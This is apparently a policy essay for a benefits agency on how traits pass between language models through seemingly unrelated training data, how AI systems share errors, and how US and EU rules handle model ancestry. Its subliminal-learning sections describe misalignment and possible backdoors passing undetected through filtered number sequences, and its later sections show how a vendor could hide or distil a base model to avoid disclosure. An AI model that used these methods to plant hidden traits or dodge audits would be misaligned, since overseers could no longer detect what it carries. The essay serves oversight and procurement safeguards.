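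A teacher model can pass on a trait to a model trained on its outputs, even when those outputs seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers made up of numbers in the right format, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of them, and asked the copy for its favourite animal. It chose the owl over 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Numbers from a teacher that had not been told it loved owls had no such effect.

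The same thing happened with a more dangerous trait. The team fine-tuned a teacher on insecure computer code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers nearly 10% of the time. The original model never did, and students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time. Language models asked to look for the hidden trait in the training data could not reliably find it. A human reviewer reading Birch's training files would probably do no better.

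The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. For instance, numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably pass its preferences to Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, and they were the only two differently named models in the experiment with the same starting weights.

A hypothetical model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why the starting point matters. Both weights start at 1. The model's answer to a number question is *a* + 2*b*, which is 3, and its preference for owls is *b*, which is 1. Fine-tuning the teacher to prefer owls raises *b* to 1.5, which also changes its number answer to 4.

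A student that starts from the same weights is trained to answer 4. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the answer, so *b* rises twice as much as *a*. The weights become 1.2 and 1.4, and the answer is 1.2 + 2.8 = 4. The student's liking for owls also rises from 1 to 1.4, although the training included no questions about owls. In a separately trained student, the number answer might still be *a* + 2*b* but the liking for owls might be 2*a* − *b*. The same training would then leave that liking unchanged at 2.4 − 1.4 = 1.

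Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If Δ is the small change that fine-tuning made to the teacher's weights, and *J* records how much each weight affects each output, the student's first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²,

which can't be negative. On any training questions, then, the first small step either moves the student towards the teacher or has no effect in that direction. With different starting weights, *J* is different for each model and the guarantee no longer holds.

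*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the subliminal learning effect to a few tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Leaving these tokens out of training largely removed the effect, and rewording the prompts often suppressed it. However, the 2026 study of subliminal learning in pre-training found that hidden traits can pass even between models with different starting weights.

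The benefits agency is most exposed if Alder and Birch both fine-tune Cedar and Birch also trains on Alder's answers. A weight test would detect the shared base. If Birch instead distils Cedar into a separate network, a weight test will correctly find separate weights, hidden traits are less likely to transfer, and ordinary imitation becomes the bigger problem. If Alder's system makes the same mistakes as Cedar, on 4 claims in 100, and Birch's model has learned three-quarters of them, the two systems will be wrong together on at least 300 claims in every 10,000, compared with 16 if their mistakes were independent.

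An agency can cause this by accident. If it gives Birch ten years of claim files for training, and Alder's system wrote the recommendations for the last three years, Birch's model will learn partly from the system it is supposed to check. The agency should first remove Alder's recommendations from the files, along with any official decisions that merely repeated them.

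## Errors shared by 350 models

Alder's and Birch's models could make the same mistakes even if a weight test found that they have separate origins and training records showed that neither learned from the other's answers or from Cedar's. Kim and colleagues measured how often this happens among more than 350 language models.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose the benefits agency's two systems each make the wrong recommendation on 10% of claims. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of claims.

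To allow for dependence, the agency can write down a 1 for every claim a system misses and a 0 for every other claim. The error correlation, ρ, is the Pearson correlation between the two systems' lists. When each system misses a share *p* of claims, the share that both miss is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the overlap expected if errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

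| Error correlation ρ | Claims both systems miss, per 10,000 | Share of Alder's mistakes that Birch catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 325 | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 550 | 45% |
| 0.75 | 775 | 22.5% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0% |

Correlation multiplies joint misses by a larger factor when the systems are more accurate. With a ρ of 0.5, joint misses are 5.5 times as common as they would be if the systems' errors were independent when each system misses 10% of cases, and about 50 times as common when each misses 1%.

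A less accurate checker can therefore catch more mistakes. If the miss rates are *a* and *b*, the share that both miss is

*ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose a rival to Birch misses 20% of claims, but its misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with Alder's. Alder and the rival would both miss the same 3.2% of claims, compared with 5.5% for Alder and Birch. In every 10,000 claims, the rival would catch 230 more of Alder's mistakes than Birch would. It would also wrongly object to 1,230 more of Alder's correct recommendations, which staff would have to review.

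*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) describes a pool of models whose forecasts are averaged. Grok 4 was individually the third most accurate model, but it was the hardest to replace because its errors were weakly correlated with those of the other models.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

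Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number of tests with shared failures at about 127 if failures were independent.

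More than one student forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the angle at one of them can be 180 degrees as well as 0. This mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first program also failed all of those 37. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher could not explain them.

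Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method, and some of his former students objected that the programs were small, casually developed and poorly tested. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided, although two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

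Voting greatly reduced failures in the 1986 data, and neither side showed that it was useless. A single program failed on 0.07% of tests on average, while a vote of three failed on 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 0.0001%.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI, using five coding tools, models from several companies and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, where 115 were expected. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

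Voting also reduced failures here, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. The worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting corrects a mistake that only one program makes, but it fails when two of the three make the same mistake.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the possible gain. Buying from different developers therefore helped, but the programs' failures were still far from independent.

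### How the models err

Kim and colleagues took models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford. Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

HELM's questions have four options, three of them wrong, so two models picking wrong options at random would pick the same one a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so chance agreement is much lower there.

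| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 33% | 13% |
| Average agreement when both models were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Pairs of models above the chance rate | 97.5% | 100% |

The chance rates are probably too low, because models choose some wrong answers more often than others. If mistaken models choose the three wrong options on a question 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, two unconnected models that both answer wrongly will agree 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

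On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture, after allowing for other differences. Some models with the same architecture presumably share weights too, so the 7.6-point difference may partly reflect shared ancestry. On HELM, agreement was only 2.2 points higher for models from the same company.

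Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement was about 13.5 points higher, even when they came from different companies. On Hugging Face the increase was about 5 points. An agency that buys the two best models on the market could therefore get two that tend to choose the same wrong answers.

On programming tasks, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones. The two studies measured different things, since one looked at which wrong answer the models chose and the other at whether programs failed the same tests. Still, an agency can't assume that more accurate models are either more or less independent of each other.

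On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the American company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. As with the tests that use only a model's interface, agreement this close is a good reason to ask a vendor whether its model descends from another.

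The agency can't put the 60% into the second-check formula, because that figure describes which wrong answer two models choose, while ρ describes how often they are wrong together. If the only possible recommendations are approval and refusal, each claim has just one wrong answer, so two systems that are both wrong always agree.

### Judges and employers

Developers often use one model to mark another's answers, and shared errors distort the marks. Suppose Alder's model acts as the judge and treats its own answers as correct. On 100 questions, Alder's model gets 80 right and Birch's gets 70. Both are right on 64 and wrong on 14. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 14, the judge gives Birch's model 64 + 8.4 = 72.4 marks, although it got only 70 questions right. If they give the same wrong answer on only a third of the 14, Birch's model gets 68.7.

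Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges on HELM overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. An agency that lets one vendor's model grade another's acceptance test needs to check the grades against human-verified answers.

The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In a simulation, each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When the employers used different language models, about 20% got none. If they all used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none.

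Some of that 20% may have been poor candidates whom any employer would reject. Employers also did best when they used the latest models, whose accuracy outweighed their higher correlation, and worst when they all shared a single model. The 20% figure matters more to a benefits claimant. If the agency sends appeals against Alder's refusals to Birch's system, correlated errors make a wrong refusal less likely to be corrected.

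### Shared mistakes and hard questions

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy in a different way. They compared how often models agree with how often models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. Two claims systems that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of claims if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, they have covered half the distance from chance to perfect agreement:

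(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

In this simple case the result equals ρ, and both systems are wrong on 5.5% of claims. The full measure also uses the probabilities models assign to each option and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Like Kim's group, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Neither measure allows for some questions being harder than others. Suppose 80% of claims are easy and each system misses 2% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each system misses 42%. Each system then misses 10% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, both systems miss

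0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² = 3.6%

of all claims, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, which shares an author with the 350-model study, reanalysed both leaderboards with an estimate of each question's difficulty. On HELM, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so a mistake that nearly all models share looks like a hard question. Even OpenAI's models seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone, and the correlation emerged as the researchers added models from other developers. They left the question open for HELM. On Hugging Face, some correlation remained, and it followed model families and developers.

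This dispute matters for explaining why models fail together. It matters less to the agency, because a claimant whose case both systems get wrong is no better off if the cause was a hard case.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) provides the best evidence against a strict monoculture. Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. They looked for monoculture, where the same people get a bad decision from every model, and multiplicity, where equally accurate models treat the same person differently. They found some support for each and concluded that neither dominates. The models were similar, but few people had no recourse with any of them.

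That seems at odds with the 20% in the hiring simulation, but each employer there rejected three-quarters of applicants, which makes rejection by everyone much more likely. The result is also more reassuring for someone who can try many models than for an agency with two, because cases that all 50 get wrong may be rare even if particular pairs share many errors. Gorecki and Hardt found that changing the prompt introduced some variety, but in the programming tests of Nogueira and colleagues, different prompts barely changed which tests failed. Asking one model twice in different words is therefore a poor substitute for a second system.

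*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a forecasting study, reports the most striking correlation but needs the most caution. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, on 568 yes-or-no questions about real events. A model's error on each question was its forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and was about the same without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

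Much of that correlation may come from the way the study defines an error. Both models' errors on a question contain the same outcome, so they tend to move together whatever the models predict. Suppose two forecasters pick random numbers between 0 and 1, and half the events happen. The variance of the outcomes is 1/4 and that of each set of forecasts is 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

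(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

The real models did better than random guessing, so 0.75 is not the right baseline for them, but it shows that 0.77 alone is weak evidence of shared mistakes. A better test would compare the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. The Upstage accusation had a similar flaw, since a component common to both lists produced most of the similarity. The résumé ratings have a milder version of this problem, because the researchers subtracted the same human rating from each model's score.

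The same study gives a tentative reason to doubt that human reviewers fail independently of AI. Across five topics, human forecasters' average errors from before ChatGPT's release correlated at 0.87 with the models' average errors. Five topics are too few to establish much, but models learn from human writing and could plausibly pick up human biases.

### Measuring shared failures on the agency's own claims

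Proof that two models have separate ancestry does not show that they fail independently. The 27 student programs had separate authors, and most of the language models that shared wrong answers came from different companies. An agency can't take the correlation between its models' failures from general studies, because it varies with the task, the models and the measure. If the agency needs models that fail independently, it has to test how often they fail together on its own cases.

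It could take 1,000 past claims for which officials have carefully established the right outcome, and run both systems on them. If each system misses 100 and they miss 55 of the same ones, then

ρ = (0.055 − 0.1²) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

With a sample of that size, the true share of joint misses could easily be anywhere from about 4% to 7%. That range excludes the 1% we would expect if the errors were independent.

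Errors in the official outcomes would distort the result, because the agency would count a false joint miss whenever the recorded outcome is wrong and both systems are right. It should ask officials to recheck the apparent joint misses and a sample of the other claims. It should also calculate the overlap separately for different kinds of claim and for wrongful refusals, because two systems could complement each other well on routine cases but both fail on a rare illness.

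Measurement becomes impractical when failures are very rare. If two systems each miss one claim in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same claim about once in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, the agency would need about 3 million claims with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli made a similar argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluding that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software requires.

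A low correlation on past claims also wouldn't rule out a backdoor that both systems inherited from Cedar, so the agency would still need to know which models its systems descend from.

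## The US government's contract clause for language models

An agency that needs to know which models its systems descend from could require its vendors to say so. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy from, spent much of 2026 writing a clause that might have done this. Both drafts of the clause, numbered GSAR 552.239-7001 after GSA's purchasing regulation, required vendors to list their models. The final version restricts foreign control and lets the government test products, but an agency can't count on it to reveal a base model. None of its known terms deals with two vendors that share a base model.

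### From a ban to a test of control

GSA released the first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, in March 2026. It would have required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, all the AI systems they used for it. It also would have banned foreign AI, including "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". The ban covered open-source model components from abroad, according to Jenner's *AI for GSA Contractors*.

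This draft did not explicitly require a vendor to name its base model, so Alder could have listed its claims software under its own brand without mentioning Cedar. The ban would have covered Cedar, since a base model is a component, but the agency would have had to discover that Alder used it. The agency could have asked Alder for proof of compliance, though only in the form of "existing commercial documentation or disclosures". If Alder had never recorded where its weights came from, it might have had no such documents to provide.

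The second draft, in June, replaced the general ban with criteria about control and jurisdiction, which PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026) summarises. The draft required contractors to maximise their use of models from companies incorporated in the United States and subject to its law, and to protect against compulsion by foreign governments. It barred components from anyone under the direction or control of a foreign adversary's government, relying on an official list of adversaries that includes China. Jenner's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the draft allowed incidental foreign components, such as open-source components or published research, if they brought no risk of foreign control.

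The June draft came closest to a lineage rule. It required contractors to disclose every language model and the companies in four roles, including "LLM Developer". If Cedar's maker counted as the developer, Alder would have had to name that company. But Alder could have argued that it was the developer itself, because it had trained the final weights.

Both drafts also let the agency choose a vendor before it saw the list. If a contract set no date, the June draft gave the vendor 120 days from the start of work to provide the list. At 50,000 claims a week, Alder's system could have processed more than 850,000 claims before the agency learned which model the system used.

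GSA issued the final text in a memo, RGO-2026-01, at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. The final text dropped the definitions of the four roles, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The duty to name the companies in those roles therefore can't have survived in its June form, though a simpler duty to list the models might have. Neither *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) nor *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) mentions a duty to list the models or to name a base model. An official should check the memo before relying on either duty.

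| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign models | Banned, including components | Banned if an adversary's government controls the source | Some requirements on origin and foreign control |
| List of models | All AI systems, within 30 days of award | All language models and the companies in four roles, by the contract's date or within 120 days of starting work | Not confirmed |
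| Suppliers covered | Anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI | Companies in the four roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Allowance for open AI | None | Incidental foreign components | Some origin duties need not flow down |

### Why open-weight models are treated differently

The final clause defines three kinds of open AI.

- A fully open model has its architecture, weights, code and datasets "publicly available for inspection".
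- An open-weight model has public weights, but its training code and data are not public.
- An open-LLM component is free, open-source software that anyone may use, study, change and redistribute.

Pythia and OLMo probably count as fully open, while DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models are generally open-weight. The Hugging Face code that Upstage used to run Solar Open could count as an open component.

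The clause sets requirements about a model's origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. The main contractor must pass these requirements on to its subcontractors, a duty known as a flow-down, unless they concern a fully open model or an open component. Will points out that this exception does not cover open-weight models.

One reason, judging by GSA's definitions, may be that an outsider can read a fully open model's training data, inspect its code and check whether the two could have produced the weights. With an open-weight model, the outsider has only the weights, which are billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably find a backdoor by reading them. According to the law firm Alston, GSA had also asked about the risk that a foreign power could covertly change a model.

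The distinction is sensible, but full openness offers less protection than it seems to. Someone still has to inspect the data, and a leading model's training set can contain trillions of tokens. In the owl experiments, language models that looked for a hidden trait in much smaller datasets could not reliably find it. The exception would also apply in full to a fully open model from a Chinese developer, although the contractor might still have origin duties of its own.

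There is a larger gap in how the clause treats open-weight models. The final clause defines a subcontractor as a company that supplies something in connection with the contract and also handles government data. If Alder simply downloaded Cedar's weights, Cedar's developer does neither, so Alder has nobody to pass the foreign-control requirements to, even though the clause makes no exception for Cedar. The missing exception matters only when another company, such as a hosting firm, runs Cedar for Alder.

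### Attestations, notices and tests

Contractors can show that they comply with three kinds of evidence: the duties they passed on to subcontractors, attestations from those subcontractors, and records of their own checks. An attestation is a signed statement with legal consequences if it is false, which can deter lying. But a hosting company can attest only to what it knows, and it may know nothing about how Alder made the weights it received.

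Contractors also have to tell the government about certain events. The deadlines below come from Wiley's alert, Will and Zava.

| Event | What the contractor must do | What the agency might learn about ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor commits a material violation of the clause | Notify the contracting officer within 72 hours | That a model breaks the foreign-control rules, if the contractor recognises this |
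| A change makes the model less accurate, less safe or more biased | Describe it within seven days of identifying it | That something changed, but not necessarily the base model |
| The contractor replaces a model | Make reasonable efforts to offer access to the new one for 30 days (major version) or 15 days (minor version) | Whatever its own tests show |
| Another company retires the model | Pass on the news within five business days of hearing it | That the product depends on that company |

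A vendor could change its base model without triggering the seven-day notice, which is required only when the product gets worse in one of the listed ways. If Alder moved from Cedar to a more accurate foreign model, it would have nothing to report. The March draft was stricter here because it required 30 days' written notice before a planned change to the information in the vendor's list of AI systems.

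Access to the successor model is more useful, because even a release that a vendor calls minor could have a new ancestor, as Vicuna 1.5 did. Fifteen days would be enough to prepare and run LLMPrint for one suspected ancestor. But the contractor only has to make "reasonable efforts", and Zava warns against reading this as a guarantee.

Under the clause, the government also "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", which could reasonably include ancestry. An agency could send Alder's product the prompts that LLMPrint generates for Cedar and compare the answers. Vendors' terms of service sometimes forbid such probing, but the clause overrides terms that conflict with it.

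In these tests, the agency can only query the product as the vendor has deployed it, with any hidden instructions and filters in place. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for automated testing, but apparently need not give the agency access to the underlying model.

For systems that work through several steps, the contractor must supply a summary of recorded actions, including decisions about which model handles a request. An outside model's name might also appear there, much as it did in the identifier in Cursor's API. But the summary covers only what the system already records, under labels that Alder writes.

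The agency could lose its best evidence when the contract ends. Contractors must then delete government data and anything they developed specially for the government, including "fine-tuned model weights", unless the agency tells them otherwise in writing. Deletion protects claimants' data, but if the agency later suspected Alder of using Cedar, it would have no copy of the weights to test.

Before that point, the agency may have a claim to some weights. Both drafts gave the government ownership of custom developments, which the March draft defined to include changes made by fine-tuning a model specifically for the government. If the final clause keeps this rule and Alder fine-tuned Cedar for this contract, the agency could ask for the resulting weights and compare them with Cedar's. Its claim would be weaker if Alder sold the same model to everyone, because the model would not be a custom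 development.

### A US vendor with a Chinese base model

Suppose Cedar is an open-weight model from a Chinese company. Alder, an American company, downloads it, fine-tunes it on old claim files and runs it on servers in Virginia. Cursor built a commercial product from Kimi K2.5 in a similar way, though not under this clause.

Under the March draft, Alder would have broken the ban on foreign components. The agency would have received a list of AI systems within 30 days of award, but Alder might have listed only its own product. Under the June draft, the agency could have waited 120 days for a list, but that list might have named Cedar's developer. Alder probably would not have qualified for the allowance for incidental components, since nearly everything its model can do came from Cedar. Alder could still have argued that a private Chinese company is not under its government's direction or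 control. The agency would then have needed evidence about the company as well as the model.

Under the final clause, the agency can't be sure of learning about Cedar at any point. Cedar's developer isn't a subcontractor, so it has no duty to report. There is no hosting company to sign an attestation. If the agency does learn about Cedar without running tests, the information will most likely come from Alder, in one of three ways:

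- Alder volunteers it in a model card or in response to a question.
- Alder decides that its use of Cedar is a material violation and reports it within 72 hours.
- The activity records happen to name Cedar.

The 72-hour duty is the only one of these with a firm deadline, and it applies only if Alder concludes that it has broken the rules, so a vendor that believes its fine-tuned model is American has nothing to report. If Cedar came from DeepSeek, the Homeland Security order would give the agency a separate reason to ask, but the agency would still have to find out that Alder had used Cedar.

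Distillation is even easier to miss. The final clause doesn't apply to language models that a contractor uses only on its internal systems. Alder could use Cedar internally to write a million practice answers, train a separate network on them and deliver only that network. The product would contain none of Cedar's weights, and Cedar would never process a claim for the government. The March draft might have covered this, since it applied to AI that a contractor used to perform a contract as well as AI that the contractor delivered. But even that draft might not have applied if Alder had distilled Cedar before winning the contract.

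The agency would have more success if it already suspected Cedar. It could run interface tests from the first day and demand an explanation if the results pointed to Cedar. The final clause also lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems. A contracting officer could therefore stop using Alder's system while waiting for an answer. Interface tests often come back positive when two models share training data but neither descends from the other, so a positive result would justify suspension more easily than termination.

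### Two US vendors with the same base model

Suppose Cedar is American, and Alder and Birch both fine-tune it. Foreign control is not an issue for either company. Each can comply with every known term of the final clause, but the second opinion the agency buys will come from a system closely related to the one it wants to check.

No one has a duty to notice that both vendors use Cedar. Alder and Birch are each responsible only for their own contract, and neither necessarily knows what the other uses. Even under the March draft, each vendor's list would have gone to the contracting officer for its own order, and the two orders might have had different officers. If both vendors had named Cedar, anyone comparing the two lists could easily have seen the overlap.

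Without names, the work grows quickly. An agency with 20 AI products has

20 × 19 / 2 = 190

pairs to compare. If it tested every pair and used a cut-off of 0.01, about two unrelated pairs would look related by chance. With a list of base models, it could sort 20 names in a few minutes and keep the tests for vendors whose answers it doubted.

The clause does help the agency answer its most important question, whether the two systems fail together. The agency has the right to run automated tests on deployed products, so it can count the past claims that both systems get wrong, and neither vendor has to reveal its base model.

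Restrictions on government data could also stop one system from learning the other's mistakes. Both drafts barred contractors from training models on government data, which included model outputs as well as officials' inputs. Birch would therefore have needed the agency's authorisation to train on Alder's recommendations. If the final clause keeps this restriction, an agency should think carefully before waiving it for a vendor whose job is to check another.

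### Objections from industry and scholars

Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, wrote to GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Will reports that the final clause passes obligations down only to subcontractors that handle government data, whereas the June draft had tied them to roles.

This argument is sound for confidentiality. If Alder runs Cedar on its own servers, Cedar's developer never sees a claimant's file, so binding that developer to data-handling rules would achieve little. But the argument is weak when applied to ancestry, because a backdoor or a tendency to refuse valid claims can be inherited through the weights regardless of who sees the data. GSA's final text reflects both views by tying flow-down to data while keeping some requirements on foreign control.

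Other groups doubted that duties could reach model developers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June clause had to flow down to companies that might have no contract with the main contractor. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, called the flow-down obligations for open-weight developers unworkable (comments summarised in PSC, 2026). ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) proposed exempting developers who publish a model but don't host a service. These groups are surely right that a company in Hangzhou that gave its model away will not sign an American subcontract. But Alder knows it chose Cedar, so the agency can get the model's name from Alder without involving the developer.

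The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) makes a related complaint that most contractors are integrators, who assemble products from other companies' parts and can't answer for the underlying model. GSA softened the standard after such comments, perhaps in response to them, and the main contractor must now use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. An integrator may well not know what data went into a model, but it should usually be able to say which model it bought, or which supplier refused to tell it.

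Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia all raised concerns about the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The software trade group BSA asked GSA to remove the foreign-based restrictions on open-source components. It made a broader case to lawmakers on 2 December, urging them to preserve access to open-weight models and citing their lower cost (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). PSC viewed the June draft more favourably and welcomed its move towards screening foreign ownership by risk.

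Cost is a stronger argument against a ban than against disclosure. Banning every product with a foreign component would leave an agency with fewer vendors and probably higher prices. If vendors only had to name the base model, the agency could still buy the product. It might accept Cedar for summarising public documents but not for deciding disability claims. Some vendors would dislike revealing a base model to competitors, but the agency could keep the name confidential.

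Scholars and campaigners focused on other parts of the clause. Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, was glad that a requirement for models to follow "unbiased AI principles" had nearly disappeared. She told Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, that the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually". She also welcomed a clearer definition of the usage records that the government wants protected. That definition resembles a test she had proposed in July. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was still worried that officials could test models for "unsolicited ideological content", because she did not know what that meant.

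The criticism of the bias rules suggests that a lineage rule should also use terms that can be defined and measured, since a contractor can't reliably comply with it otherwise. "Which model's weights did you start from?" is a much clearer question than whether a model is ideologically neutral, and an agency with access to the weights can often check the answer. "Is your model American?" is closer to the neutrality question, since Alder and a suspicious official could agree on all the facts and still answer it differently.

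### Which contracts contain the clause

GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, which changes its purchasing rules before the formal rulemaking is complete. Under an April version of the same memo, GSA's buyers must follow deviation text instead of the published regulation (GSA (2026)). Contracting officers could use the clause as soon as GSA issued it, and they may add it to existing contracts at their discretion. The clause covers products in which a language model is a material feature and processes government data, such as chatbots and tools that draft documents. It does not cover an image classifier with no language model, even if the classifier shares an ancestor with another agency's system.

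The biggest question is when the clause will reach the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. GSA updates the schedule through numbered "refreshes". In March, GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA had postponed the clause from Refresh 31 to Refresh 32. By October, GSA planned to include it in Refresh 34, due on 6 November 2026. Whether GSA issued that refresh on that date is unconfirmed.

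A refresh does not bind existing vendors immediately. When GSA was planning Refresh 32, the law firm Bradley (2026) expected it to send schedule holders a mass modification of their contracts and give them 60 days to accept it or risk losing their place on the schedule. If Refresh 34 went out on time and works the same way, vendors have until 5 January 2027 to accept. An agency that buys from the schedule before then should check whether its vendor has accepted the new terms.

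Memo M-25-22 from the White House budget office, OMB, steers agencies towards "American AI", which JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* explains as AI developed and produced in the United States. The March draft borrowed its definition of an American AI system from that memo. This preference for American products does not require vendors to disclose what their models came from, and Alder could argue that it produced its model in Virginia. European rules instead put documentation duties on the companies that develop models.

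GSA still has to complete a formal rulemaking, with another public comment period. Agencies that want vendors to name their base models could ask for that requirement during the rulemaking, or add it to their own orders in the meantime.

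## European documentation duties and the AI bill of materials

European law requires developers of large AI models to keep records, and the standard form for these records has a line for the base model. Regulators and companies that build on the model can obtain these records, but an agency that buys a finished product generally can't, so it has to ask for the same information in its contract. The vendor can supply it in an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the models, data and software in a product, though the list itself doesn't prove that the information is true.

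### What developers must document

The EU's AI Act places these duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops the model and releases it in the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

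Suppose Cedar has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, which the guidelines also use, training took

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations,

so Cedar counts as a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for its developer:

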